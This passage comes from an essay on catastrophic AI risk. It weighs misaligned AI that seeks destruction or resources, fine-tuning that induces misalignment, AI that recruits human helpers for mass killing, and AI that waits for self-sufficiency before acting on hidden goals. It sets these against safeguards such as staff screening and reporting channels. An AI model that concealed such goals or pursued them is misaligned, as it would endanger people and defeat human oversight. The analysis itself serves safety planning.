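People can also change the AI instead of asking it. Anyone can fine-tune a model that its developer has released for download, and experiments on emergent misalignment show that a few thousand bad examples can be enough to alter its behaviour broadly. But in the tests by Domingues and colleagues, all eight models became less coherent, and the share of coherent answers fell by as much as 27 percentage points. A less coherent AI is less likely to carry out a long and difficult plan, though a person who trained it more skilfully might avoid the loss of coherence.

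An AI that got its goal from a person also has one willing helper from the start. If people are as likely to help as to report the request, this doubles a five-helper plan's chance of finding all its helpers before someone reports it, from 3% to 6%. If the plan needs only one helper, the AI doesn't have to look for anyone. For deliberate destruction, the first factor may therefore be close to 1, and our safety would depend on the AI refusing or on the plan being too difficult.

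### Where to put the effort

Someone who thinks destructive goals are the main danger, whether they arise by accident or on purpose, should concentrate on the few points where destruction still needs people. That means carefully selecting people with rare skills or access, and giving them a quick way to report a strange request to somebody who will take it seriously. It also means training AI systems to refuse such requests and restricting who can retrain the most capable ones. These measures would also protect against a resource-seeking AI, which would need the same helpers to kill the same people, and against human attackers who had no help from AI.

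If open-ended resource goals are the main danger, knowing how much AI still depends on people matters more. Cotra's proposed count of the people AI needs would be valuable, as would better ways to detect long-term goals before that count nears zero. Governments might also slow the automation of the last jobs that machines can't do, although companies would have strong reasons to resist.

The Hugging Face case suggests that developers could address short-term goals by removing impossible tasks from their tests, isolating agents properly, and giving agents an easy way to tell a human that something is wrong. For an AI with limited goals, Barnett's proposal of property and contracts may be enough.

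In the invented example, making mass killing ten times as hard before self-sufficiency would reduce the danger by about 0.07 percentage points. Halving the share of misaligned AIs with resource goals would reduce it by about 4.5 points, nearly all of it after self-sufficiency. This strongly favours work on resource goals, but it depends on the guess that half of those AIs would choose mass killing once they could do without us. If only 1% would, halving their share would reduce the danger by only about 0.1 points. We also know much more about how to screen staff than about how to find out what goals an AI has.

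The two approaches can conflict. Keeping AI dependent on people for longer restrains an AI that wants resources but not one that wants destruction, and it prolongs the period in which destructive goals may be the greater danger. If the figures for the first period describe the risk per decade, extending that period by 40 years would add a risk of 4 × 0.075%, or 0.3%, and postpone one of about 9.5%. The extension looks worthwhile only if people use the 40 years to learn how to detect and correct misaligned goals.

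Work on safeguards and on detecting misaligned AIs has to happen before AI is self-sufficient. Safeguards that rely on people refusing to help don't work against an AI that no longer needs their help, and by then it is too late to find out which AIs were waiting to be self-sufficient before acting on misaligned goals.
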